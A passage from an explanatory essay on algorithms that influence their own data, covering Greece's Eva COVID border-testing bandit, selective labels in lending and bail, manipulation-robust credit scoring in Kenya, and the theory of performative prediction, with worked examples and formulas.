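2. Test a traveller from the group with the higher draw.
3. If the result is positive, add 1 to that group's $a$. If it is negative, add 1 to its $b$.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new distributions.

A's draws almost always fall between 1% and 3.5%, because 500 tests have narrowed down the estimate of its rate. B's draws vary much more. One round might produce 1.9% for A and 0.6% for B, so A gets the test, and the next might produce 1.7% and 2.8%, so B gets it. B has about a 27% chance of having the higher draw and getting the next test, even though its average is lower. That chance falls to about 5% if another 100 tests of B find no infections, and rises to roughly 75% if they find four.

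The method is simple enough to use in a shopping mall, where *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) used it to adjust how a guide robot spoke to people, after a short phase in which the robot tried every option equally. In a *contextual bandit*, the best choice can also depend on the person. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) applied Thompson sampling to four kinds of message encouraging people to exercise. Its program randomly draws a set of coefficients that link people's characteristics, such as confidence in their own ability, to how well each kind of message works. It sends the kind with the highest predicted benefit, then uses the response to update the probabilities from which it draws the coefficients.

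### What Eva changed

The most important difference between the border and the textbook problem was that infection rates kept changing. Thompson sampling tests B less and less as evidence builds up that B is safe, but a country that was safe in July might not be in August. Eva therefore used only the last 14 days of results. Its designers also widened the distributions every day, discounting the evidence behind them, so that any type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight. They calculated that 500 tests would usually distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%.

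For countries with few visitors, the program borrowed information from the others, a method called *empirical Bayes*. If $n$ is the number of recent tests on a type, $\bar r$ the share that were positive, and $r_0$ the average rate across types, its estimate was

$$\hat r = \frac{S}{S+n}\,r_0 + \frac{n}{S+n}\,\bar r.$$

$S$ sets how many tests a type needs before its own results outweigh the general average. In the example above, $S$ is 50 and $r_0$ is 2%, so after 20 negative tests B's estimate is $(50/70) \times 2\%$, or 1.4% as before. The starting allowance and the weighted average are therefore the same calculation, but Eva calculated $S$ and $r_0$ from the test results instead of relying on guesses.

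Delayed results caused another problem, because the program had to assign a whole day's tests at once, before many results from the previous two days had arrived. Suppose a country's estimated infection rate was low but very uncertain. An ordinary bandit algorithm would normally test a few of its travellers, see the results and move on to other countries. Without those results, it would keep choosing the same country, perhaps for thousands of tests.

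Eva's designers solved this by having the program count each pending test as if its expected result had already come in. A pending test on a type with estimated rate $\hat r$ adds $\hat r$ to $a$ and $1-\hat r$ to $b$. Seventy pending tests on group B would move it from Beta(1, 69) to Beta(2, 138). The average stays at 1.4%, but the standard deviation shrinks by about 30%, so the algorithm has less reason to test more of group B. Bastani and colleagues recalculated the allocation for 1 September 2020 with and without this step. With it, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from a country with 2.89 infections per 1,000 and very few travellers from a country with 0.54. Without it, the algorithm would have tested only about 30% of travellers from the first country and more than half of those from the second.

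The designers also replaced Thompson's random draws with a non-random score for each type, called an *optimistic Gittins index*, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated infection rate. The program assigned one test at a time to the highest-scoring type that still had untested travellers, recalculating that type's score after each test, until the tests ran out. Where it could, it chose a traveller at the port with the most tests left, to save tests at small ports for rarer types. The designers preferred this score partly because it was easier to explain. Some of their collaborators initially thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries that looked fairly safe, but were more receptive after seeing charts of how wide the margins of error were.

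After mid-August, about 40% of tests went to travellers who would not have been tested under pure exploitation, which means testing only the types with the highest estimated infection rates. Most of these travellers came from medium-risk types, so the average estimated infection rate among the people tested was only about 20% lower than under pure exploitation.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many institutions learn only about the people they select. A bank sees repayment only from its own borrowers, and a court sees whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants release. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Doctors have known a version of it for longer as *verification bias*. The measured accuracy of a diagnostic test can be wrong if doctors give the definitive test to only some patients and choose them partly by how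 ill they look (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example of how the problem can completely hide a mistake. In terms of loans, suppose every applicant would repay, but nine tenths of them have a feature that the bank's model counts against them. The bank lends only to the remaining tenth, who all repay. Its records therefore show no errors, and it cannot tell from the data that it is turning away nine good customers for every one it accepts.

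Bail is even harder, because the judge may know things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who seem reliable in court, and 6 of them fail to appear. Of the 40 whom the judge detains, 16 would have failed to appear if released. A model trained only on the released defendants would estimate the risk at 10%, but the risk for all defendants with this file is 22%. More cases decided in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

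D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that researchers have to evaluate a new tool for such decisions using data produced by the system they hope to improve. Such data sometimes support only a range of possible values, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives for cases where the judge saw more than the records contain. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts account for the judge's choices and that defendants of every kind had some chance of release. Fairness is also difficult to check, because it requires comparing people whose outcomes are missing. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that simple fixes don't guarantee fair lending over time. Their own method fills in missing outcomes with a second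 model and corrects for that model's errors. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system with access to every outcome.

Eva's data were much less biased. Among travellers of the same type at the same port, the program chose whom to test at random, so those it tested were not systematically healthier or sicker than those it didn't test. Border agents added tests at their own discretion for only 0.6% of arrivals, and the researchers left those tests out of their analysis.

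### Estimating what another policy would have found

Without such randomisation, records can be badly misleading. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) develops methods for predicting how changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine would affect its advertising. It begins with a puzzle about two ads at the top of a results page. The table shows how often people clicked on the second ad, depending on how clickable Bing's model had rated each ad.

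| | Second ad rated low | Second ad rated high | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top ad rated low** | 5.1% | 18.1% | 6.2% |
| **Top ad rated high** | 4.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |

Across all pages, a strong top ad seems to increase clicks on the second ad, but among second ads with similar ratings, it seems to reduce them. The difference is probably because strong top ads appear more often when people are shopping, and shoppers click on more ads of every kind. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* warns that another factor, one that was not recorded, could reverse the conclusion again.

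If a system has chosen at random, with known probabilities, there is a way out called *importance weighting*. Let $y_i$ be 1 if traveller $i$ is infected and 0 otherwise, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the traveller gets a test, and let $p_i$ be the probability of the test. Since $Z_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, whether or not the traveller is infected,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Z_i\,y_i}{p_i}\right] = \frac{p_i\,y_i}{p_i} = y_i.$$

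So each infection found counts as $1/p_i$ infections. If the program tests a group with probability 0.05 and finds three infections, they stand for about $3/0.05 = 60$ in the whole group. A different policy that tested traveller $i$ with probability $q_i$ would catch a fraction $q_i$ of those infections on average, so the estimate of its total catch is

$$\sum_i \frac{q_i}{p_i}\,Z_i\,y_i.$$

Suppose a targeted policy uses 1,690 tests on a hypothetical day with 10,000 arrivals. Random testing with the same number of tests would give each traveller a 16.9% chance of being tested.

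| | Arrivals | Chance of a test | Infections found | Estimated infections | Random testing would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High-risk types** | 1,400 | 0.90 | 18 | 20 | 3.4 |
| **Other types** | 8,600 | 0.05 | 3 | 60 | 10.1 |

The targeted policy found 21 infections, about 1.55 times the 13.5 that random testing would have found, as estimated without running the random policy.

However, most of the 13.5 depends on three people. If the low-risk types contained 60 infected travellers, the number found would vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each extra one would add 20 to the estimate. If each traveller is tested with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the estimate is $\sqrt{60(1-p)/p}$, which is about 8 when $p$ is 0.5 and 34 when it is 0.05. When $p$ is 0.001, it is 245. On 94% of days the program would then find nobody and estimate zero, and on most of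 the others it would find one person and estimate 1,000.

When $p$ is zero, there is no estimate. A group with no infections and a group with hundreds produce identical records if nobody in either is tested, so data from a policy that never explores can't show whether testing the neglected group would have been better. The remedy is to guarantee every option a minimum chance of being chosen. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses AI systems whose fast component decides which actions go ahead, proposes following the usual policy with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise choosing from a fixed distribution that covers every option. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50 equally likely options, each has at least a 0.2% chance on every draw. Independently auditing rejected options at a fixed rate would also work.

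Bastani and colleagues used importance weighting to compare Eva with simpler policies. They estimate that in August and September, random testing with the same number of tests at each port would have found 54% as many infections as Eva did (plus or minus 9 points), which means Eva found about 1.85 times as many. In October the ratio fell to 1.36, because fewer people were arriving and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. The choice of whom to test matters less when a larger share of arrivals can be tested.

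The comparison with policies based on public data is more demanding, since most European countries were using published figures to set their travel rules. In the peak season, Eva found 1.45 times as many infections per test as a policy that tested travellers in proportion to their country's reported cases, 1.37 times as many as one based on deaths, and 1.25 times as many as one based on the share of tests that were positive. In October it found 9% to 14% more infections per test than these policies, but its lead over the one based on cases was smaller than the margin of error.

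The researchers found little in the published figures for a better formula to use. They trained models to identify countries where more than 0.5% of travellers were infected. Given one such country and one below the threshold, models using only public data ranked the riskier one higher 50% to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The infection rates were Eva's own noisy estimates, so the public data may be somewhat more informative than these results suggest. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that people who travelled to Greece that summer were probably younger, wealthier and less cautious than the people being tested in their home countries. Published case counts also lagged behind infections among travellers, typically by nine days.

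I have some reservations about these figures.

Eva's designers evaluated the system themselves. To keep the estimates stable, they dropped the most extreme 2.5% of the weights, which is common practice, and removed the same cases from Eva's total. But large weights belong to travellers Eva was unlikely to test, so the comparison leaves out some of those travellers. The calculation also treats all travellers from a country alike, which probably understates Eva's advantage. Where Eva had concentrated on a risky region, the calculation overstates what random testing would have found.

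These comparisons don't isolate the value of exploration, because none of the rival policies uses Eva's test results but never explores. Such a policy would be hard to evaluate by reweighting. Its choices in September would depend on August results that it would have collected differently, so the weights for each decision would have to be multiplied together. If two policies agree on each choice with probability one half, they agree on ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. The gains are good evidence for using fresh data on travellers to target tests, but the case for exploring rests on the argument about groups A and B and on how quickly infection rates could change.

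The estimates also assume that testing does not affect who arrives. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption and recommend checking it constantly. A search engine that shows more ads may earn more today but lose users over the following weeks, which an analysis of single pages would miss. At the border, the test results did affect who came, because officials used them to decide which countries' travellers had to bring a negative test. That requirement cut non-essential travel by about 39%. The researchers estimate that imposing it early kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught.

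Bastani released the code so other countries could adapt it, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Large deployments in healthcare are still unusual, though. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a 2025 review, found that most studies had tested their methods in simulations. It highlighted Eva as one of the few systems that had solved large problems in practice.

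### Travellers as experimental subjects

Exploration means doing something to one person partly to learn how to treat others. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, argues that systems which experiment automatically raise urgent ethical questions because they are spreading to services many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares such systems with medical research, where abuses led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979. It argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without comparable checks.

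There is a good reply in Eva's case, because Greece was going to use all its tests anyway, so exploration changed who was tested but not how many people were. The burden was a swab and a day or two of isolation, and the random testing that Greece had first planned would also have selected many low-risk travellers. Never testing the groups that looked safe would have exposed everyone else to undetected outbreaks in those groups. The designers also consulted lawyers, epidemiologists and officials about what to ask on the form, and left out questions they considered invasive, such as occupation. That protected travellers' privacy, but it leaves open whether a government should tell people that it may pick them for testing partly to learn from their results.

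The reply is weaker when exploring may be worse for the person concerned. A bank that lends to unlikely borrowers to learn about them will leave some with debts they can't repay, and a court that released defendants at random would put other people at risk. Sometimes existing variation in decisions can replace an experiment. In New York City, whether a defendant gets a strict or lenient judge is largely a matter of chance, so researchers can observe what happened to some people whom a stricter judge would have detained.

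Designers can also limit how much harm an algorithm may do while it explores, but this slows learning, especially when results are delayed. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves a limit on how well such an algorithm can perform by comparing two situations, one where a new option is slightly better than the established ones and one where it is slightly worse. Trying the option often breaks the safety limit if it is worse, while trying it rarely misses out on a lot if it is better. When results arrive in batches, the difficulty depends on the sum of the squared batch sizes. For 100 decisions, that sum is 100 if results arrive one at a time and 1,000 if they arrive ten at a time.

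## Phone-based scoring in Kenya: when people adapt to the model

Travellers to Greece could do little to change how Eva rated them, short of lying about where they lived. People who borrow through a phone app have more influence over their scores. Digital lenders use an algorithm to turn data on how applicants use their phones into a credit score. Once applicants know which habits raise the score, they can adopt those habits without becoming more likely to repay.

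Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested how much people would change their behaviour in response to a scoring rule, and whether the rule could allow for this in advance. They ran their experiment in Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had a digital loan outstanding in 2018. Gaming was already a problem for digital lenders. The researchers cite a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 from it in a single day.

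### Paying people to look rich

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app called Smart Sensing. The app ran in the background and turned records of calls, texts, app use and battery charging into more than 1,000 measures of behaviour. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they instead began a new challenge every Wednesday that paid participants according to their phone use.

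In control weeks the payment was the same whatever people did, so the data showed how they used their phones when they had nothing to gain. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they fitted a particular description, such as being a high earner or being intelligent. Some saw only the description. Others also saw the formula and could use sliders to try out different numbers of calls and texts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) give an example formula in the study's online appendix: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

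People responded to the single-behaviour challenges, and responded much more when the behaviour was easy to change. Each extra cent paid per text sent led to about 25 more texts a week, though with a wide margin of error, while each extra cent paid per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

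The researchers summarised these responses in a simple model. Suppose someone naturally makes $x_0$ calls a week, and the app pays $w$ cents per call. Making $x$ calls instead costs that person $\tfrac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$ in money and trouble, so small changes are cheap and large ones expensive. The best choice maximises $wx - \tfrac{c}{2}(x-x_0)^2$, which gives

$$x = x_0 + \frac{w}{c}.$$

The estimated $c$ was 0.48 for calls made and 0.035 for texts sent, so paying people one cent per call would add about two calls, and paying one cent per text would add about 29 texts. $c$ was higher for incoming calls and texts than for outgoing ones, because incoming ones depend on other people, and it was extremely high for measures such as the average length of a call. It also varied between people, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour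 as someone at the 10th.

This variation makes call counts a misleading sign of income. Suppose high earners make 50 calls a week and low earners make 40. If everyone adds 10, the gap is still 10, and a lender can subtract 10 from every count. But if a low earner with time to spare adds 20 and a busy high earner adds 5, the low earner looks richer.

### A rule that allows for gaming

The researchers compared two scoring rules, each using at most three features. They fitted the standard one to the control weeks with LASSO, a form of regression that drops the less useful features. It takes behaviour as given. For the other, which they call *strategy-robust*, they chose the weights that would give the smallest error after people had responded to those same weights. With a single feature, a target $y$ and a constant $a$, this means minimising

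$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - a - w\left(x_0 + \frac{w}{c}\right)\right)^2\right],$$

where $c$ differs from person to person. The weight $w$ appears twice, once in the score and once in the behaviour that the score rewards. These were the two rules for spotting high earners:

| | Cost of changing it ($c$) | Standard rule (cents each) | Robust rule (cents each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls made** | 0.480 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
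| **Texts sent** | 0.035 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| **Texts received** | 0.037 | +0.07 | 0 |
| **Evening texts** | 0.057 | 0 | −0.12 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are expensive to fake, and cut the weight on texts.

Participants who saw the formula for high earners made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks. The standard rule rewarded both changes, but neither estimate was precise. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners seem to have guessed wrong, since they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though these changes could be due to chance. Across all the challenges of this kind, about 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they did not.

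To compare the rules, Björkegren and colleagues measured the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid based on their true characteristics. The table shows this error in dollars, averaged over all characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Control weeks, nothing to gain** | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| **Formula hidden** | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| **Formula shown** | 4.64 | 4.13 |

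The robust rule was slightly less accurate than the standard rule on the data used to fit both. When people saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's. If the rules were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead would have kept the error within 9% of the hidden standard rule's. This smaller increase matters where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

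These figures are averages over very different targets. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5%, which could easily be chance. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, so neither rule predicted them well. The targets also included the number of texts a participant had sent in the first control week. People can easily game a rule that looks for heavy texters by sending more texts, so targets like this probably account for a good part of the average gain. The cost model also overestimated the harm, predicting an error of $7.78 for the standard rule when participants could see the formula, against the actual $4.64. But participants stood to gain at most about $10 a week, and borrowers with more at stake and more time to learn might cause larger errors.

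A lender that wants a robust rule has to find out how hard each behaviour is for people to change, but it may not be able to run an experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research staff, to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, using the guesses made the income rule considerably more accurate and the intelligence rule only negligibly worse.

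As a longer-term example, Wadia and colleagues reproduce charts of a poverty index that government officials used to decide who qualified for welfare. Households were eligible if they scored below a threshold. When officials introduced the threshold, the scores formed a bell curve. Within a decade, the entire peak had moved below the threshold, so almost the whole population qualified. Wadia and colleagues attribute this to people learning to manipulate their scores, though the charts alone cannot rule out a real rise in poverty.

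*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cites more direct evidence from elsewhere. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided eligibility for social programmes. The resulting manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget, and there were stories of families hiding possessions and borrowing children. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey.

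### Committing first and catching up later

Researchers call the general problem *strategic classification*: an institution scores people, and the people can change their features to get a better score. Its usual formulation is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one party, the leader, commits to a choice and the others respond after seeing it. If $x^*(\theta)$ is a person's best response to a model with parameters $\theta$, the institution looks for

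$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(f_\theta(x^*(\theta)),\, y)\,].$$

The solution is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. It usually differs from a Nash equilibrium, where the model must be the best response to people's current behaviour. A leader can choose a model that doesn't fit current data best, because people would react to a better-fitting model in ways that leave the leader worse off.

An invented example makes the difference concrete. A lender wants to score people on a trait that one feature measures perfectly as long as nobody tries to influence it. The trait has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the lender puts a weight $w$ on the feature, each person raises it by $w$ times their gaming ability, as in the Kenyan model. The lender subtracts the average rise, but gaming ability varies between people with a variance of 2 and is unrelated to the trait. The average squared error is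 then

$$(1-w)^2 + 2w^4.$$

The first term is the error from underusing the genuine information, and the second is the noise from gaming. Ordinary training on data from before the rule gives $w=1$, because the feature predicted perfectly then. Once people respond, the error is 2, twice what it would be if the lender ignored the feature and gave everyone the same score.

The lender could retrain on the new data. When people have responded to a weight $w$, the weight that best fits their data is $1/(1+2w^2)$. Repeated retraining therefore gives 1, 0.33, 0.82, 0.43, 0.73 and so on, converging to 0.59. At this Nash equilibrium, the weight is the best fit to the behaviour it causes, and the error is 0.41. A lender that commits to $w = 0.5$ does better, with an error of 0.375. It would be tempted to raise the weight afterwards, since 0.5 is too low for the data it then sees, but a higher weight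 would encourage more gaming.

Repeated retraining may not settle on a stable rule. In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that a standard regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded. Retraining on the manipulated data reduced the error in use to 1,491. The next round raised it to 4,215, because the second rule had largely stopped rewarding the behaviour that was easiest to fake, so people stopped faking it and it looked informative again. The researchers' strategy-robust rule had an error of 7 from the start. They chose the numbers in this simulation to show how badly retraining can go. In simulations based on the Kenyan phone data, about four rounds of retraining did almost as well as the robust rule, but further rounds made the results worse.

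So far, people have responded at once, before the institution does anything else. Wadia and colleagues describe research in which people take time to adapt, and the institution can update its model more slowly or more quickly than people adapt. If it updates slowly, people settle into their response to one model before the next arrives. The institution sees the full consequences of each model and can search for the one that works best after people adapt, so it remains the leader. If it updates quickly, the model has already adjusted to whatever people are doing, so people learn which behaviour benefits them once the model has responded to it, and in effect they become the leader.

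The two speeds can therefore produce different equilibria from the same incentives, and in some settings both sides prefer the one that results from fast updates. This is probably because gaming brings little lasting benefit when the model soon adjusts to it, so people put less effort into it. But this formulation treats the whole population as one player. A single borrower among millions has no influence on how the model changes, so the prospect of an update gives them no reason to game it less.

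### Models that shape their own data

A prediction can change the data even when people don't act strategically. A bank that predicts a borrower has a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives this example in a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Strategic classification is a special case of that theory.

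The theory replaces the fixed source of data with a *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. It includes every way in which people, or the institutions acting on the predictions, respond. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

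A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the current model produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model back. In the lender's example, 0.5 is optimal and 0.59 is stable.

Suppose a music service is deciding how heavily to promote jazz, and call the amount of promotion $\theta$. The loss is $\theta^2/2 - z\theta$, where $\theta^2/2$ is the harm from crowding out other music, $z\theta$ is the benefit from promotion, and $z$ is how much a listener likes jazz. Promotion also makes people like jazz more, so the average of $z$ is $1 + 0.25\theta$.

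For any fixed set of listeners, the loss is lowest when $\theta$ equals their average liking. A service that starts without promotion measures an average of 1 and sets $\theta$ to 1. That raises the average to 1.25, so it retrains and sets $\theta$ to 1.25, then 1.3125, and so on. The sequence tends to $4/3$, where $\theta = 1 + 0.25\theta$. This is the stable model. The optimum takes the effect of promotion into account:

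$$PR(\theta) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - (1 + 0.25\theta)\theta = 0.25\theta^2 - \theta,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 2$. The average loss is −1 there and about −0.89 at the stable model. Retraining misses the optimum because each round treats the listeners' tastes as a fact about them, when they are partly a result of the previous round.

At each round the distance from $4/3$ shrinks to a quarter of what it was. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this using three quantities. The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit, measured by the average distance one would have to shift the data points. The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move by one unit. The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.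 If two models differ by a distance $d$, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, which changes the gradient by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its lowest point moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

and repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the jazz example $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the other two are 1. If the average liking were $1 + 1.5\theta$ instead, retraining from 0 would give 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and so on without limit.

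A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters, so this theorem does not cover the models behind most recent progress. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, not to its parameters. Borrowers, for example, care about their credit score, and two networks with different parameters may give them the same one. Common losses such as squared error are strongly convex in the prediction. Mofakhami and colleagues show that retraining then converges to a stable network or close to one, as long as small changes in the predictions have small enough effects on the data. They measure those effects more strictly than Perdomo and colleagues did, requiring, for instance, that no change of model makes possible a kind of case that was impossible before.

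### When no single model is stable

A small change in a prediction can have a large effect if somebody acts on a threshold. Suppose the students in a class are identical, and their school forecasts the share $\theta$ who will graduate. If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, the school helps all of them and they all graduate. If it is higher, the school does nothing and they all fail. After a forecast of 0, everyone graduates, so the school retrains its model and forecasts 1. Then nobody gets help and everyone fails, so the school retrains and forecasts 0 again. No forecast is stable, because none matches the outcome it leads to. Farina and Perdomo use the same mathematics, without the school, to show that stable models need not exist.

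Even when a stable model exists, it may be infeasible to compute. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is clearly above 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard, as is computing a Nash equilibrium in general. This holds even if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change gradually with the model.

Their own theorem avoids both problems by letting the institution choose at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. For example, the school could retrain on all its past results instead of only the latest ones, and forecast their average. Starting from 0, its forecasts would be 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. The results would keep alternating between everyone graduating and everyone failing, but the forecasts would approach 1/2. When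 half the results are successes and half are failures, a fixed forecast of 1/2 has the lowest squared error, so drawing at random from a long run of these forecasts is very nearly stable. Drawing from the original method's alternating forecasts of 0 and 1 is not stable, because their squared error is always 1, while a constant forecast of 1/2 would have an error of 0.25 on the same data.

Farina and Perdomo prove that this works for any no-regret algorithm, no matter how people respond. Suppose the algorithm deploys models $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ in turn, and in each round one new case $z_t$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. Let $\theta'$ be any alternative model.

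1. By the definition of regret, the average loss of the deployed models on the cases that actually arrived exceeds that of $\theta'$ on the same cases by at most $\text{Regret}_T/T$.
2. Stability concerns expected losses, not losses on the particular cases that arrived. In each round, luck in the draw of $z_t$ makes the comparison with $\theta'$ look better or worse than it should. The algorithm has fixed $\theta_t$ before the draw, so these errors average zero, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, even though later models depend on earlier draws.
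3. In expectation, therefore, the first statement also holds for fresh data. If $L_t(\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model $\theta$ on the data that $\theta_t$ produces, then, on average over the draws,

$$\frac{L_1(\theta_1) + \dots + L_T(\theta_T)}{T} \;-\; \frac{L_1(\theta') + \dots + L_T(\theta')}{T} \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T}.$$

The left side equals how much better $\theta'$ would do on the data of a mixture that picks each of the $T$ models equally often. This gap goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, so the mixture becomes stable.

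The proof needs no assumption about $\mathcal{D}$ because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that adapts to the model can be no harder to handle than such an opponent. If the loss is convex, gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps is a no-regret method, and the bound on the remaining gap halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The same argument works when several lenders' models jointly shape the data each one receives.

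In practice, the school or lender has to keep drawing from old models, so two identical applicants may get different scores on different days. The algorithm also needs the outcome of each case, which a bank doesn't observe when it turns an applicant away. The guarantee applies only to the data that the mixture produced. If the institution had used $\theta'$ all along, the data would have been different, and the theorem doesn't cover how well $\theta'$ would have done on them.

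### Is stability worth wanting?

That limitation can be serious. Suppose instead that listeners in the jazz example have no interest in jazz until the service promotes it, that their average liking is $0.75\theta$, and that promotion can range from 0 to 1. Starting from full promotion, retraining gives 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on towards 0. The condition for convergence holds, since $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.75. But the performative risk is $\theta^2/2 - 0.75\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2$, so full promotion was the best choice and the stable model, which doesn't promote jazz at all, is the worst. Each round of retraining loses money, even though it chooses the best model for the previous round's data. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable models can maximise the performative risk, and leave open what would ensure that they minimise it.

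Perdomo and colleagues prove that when people respond weakly to a model, any stable model is close to any optimal one, provided the loss is strongly convex and changes gradually with the data. But in that case, ordinary training with an occasional update also works reasonably well. As the response gets stronger, a stable model becomes a less reliable guide to the best one.

Optimality also has a drawback, which appears in an example by Perdomo and colleagues about forecasting a biased coin. To apply it to loans, with invented numbers, suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay if the bank treated them alike. A repayment forecast above 50% gets borrowers better terms and makes them more likely to repay, and a forecast below 50% does the opposite. If each percentage point of distance from 50% shifts repayment by a fifth of a point, the stable model forecasts that 75%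 and 25% will repay, and they do. The model with the lowest squared error forecasts 83% and 17%, although 77% and 23% repay. Exaggerating the difference between the groups lowers its error because it pushes their repayment rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes repayment easier to predict. Borrowers in the weaker group would be better off with the stable model, which isn't rewarded for making them default.

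Neither standard helps much if the loss leaves out what people care about. If the school forecasts 0.50, its squared error is 0.25, and all its students get help and graduate. If it forecasts 0.51, its squared error is 0.26, and none of them get help or graduate.

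## Route recommendations: when many people want the same scarce thing

Drivers who follow a navigation app get in each other's way, which borrowers who game a lender's credit score rarely do. This is why Jordan thinks a service can safely recommend one film to everybody, but not one street. Wadia and colleagues explain that films and books are no longer scarce, because anyone can stream a film or order a book printed on demand. A road to the airport, however, has room for only so many cars. If an app recommends that road to every driver as the fastest route, the road soon stops being the fastest, even if it was when each driver asked.

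In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly listed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent drivers through Perthshire villages on a single-lane road. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that traffic in both directions overwhelmed the road and that some drivers had to reverse to get out. A software error caused that jam, but drivers with accurate information can also slow each other down.

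### How sensible choices produce a slow road

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to the same town every morning. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do. It is never slower than the long road, so everyone takes it, and at this equilibrium every trip takes 60 minutes. If 500 drivers took each road, half would need 60 minutes and half 30, an average of 45, and nobody would be slower than before. But each driver on the long road could save almost 30 minutes by switching, so the even split would not last.

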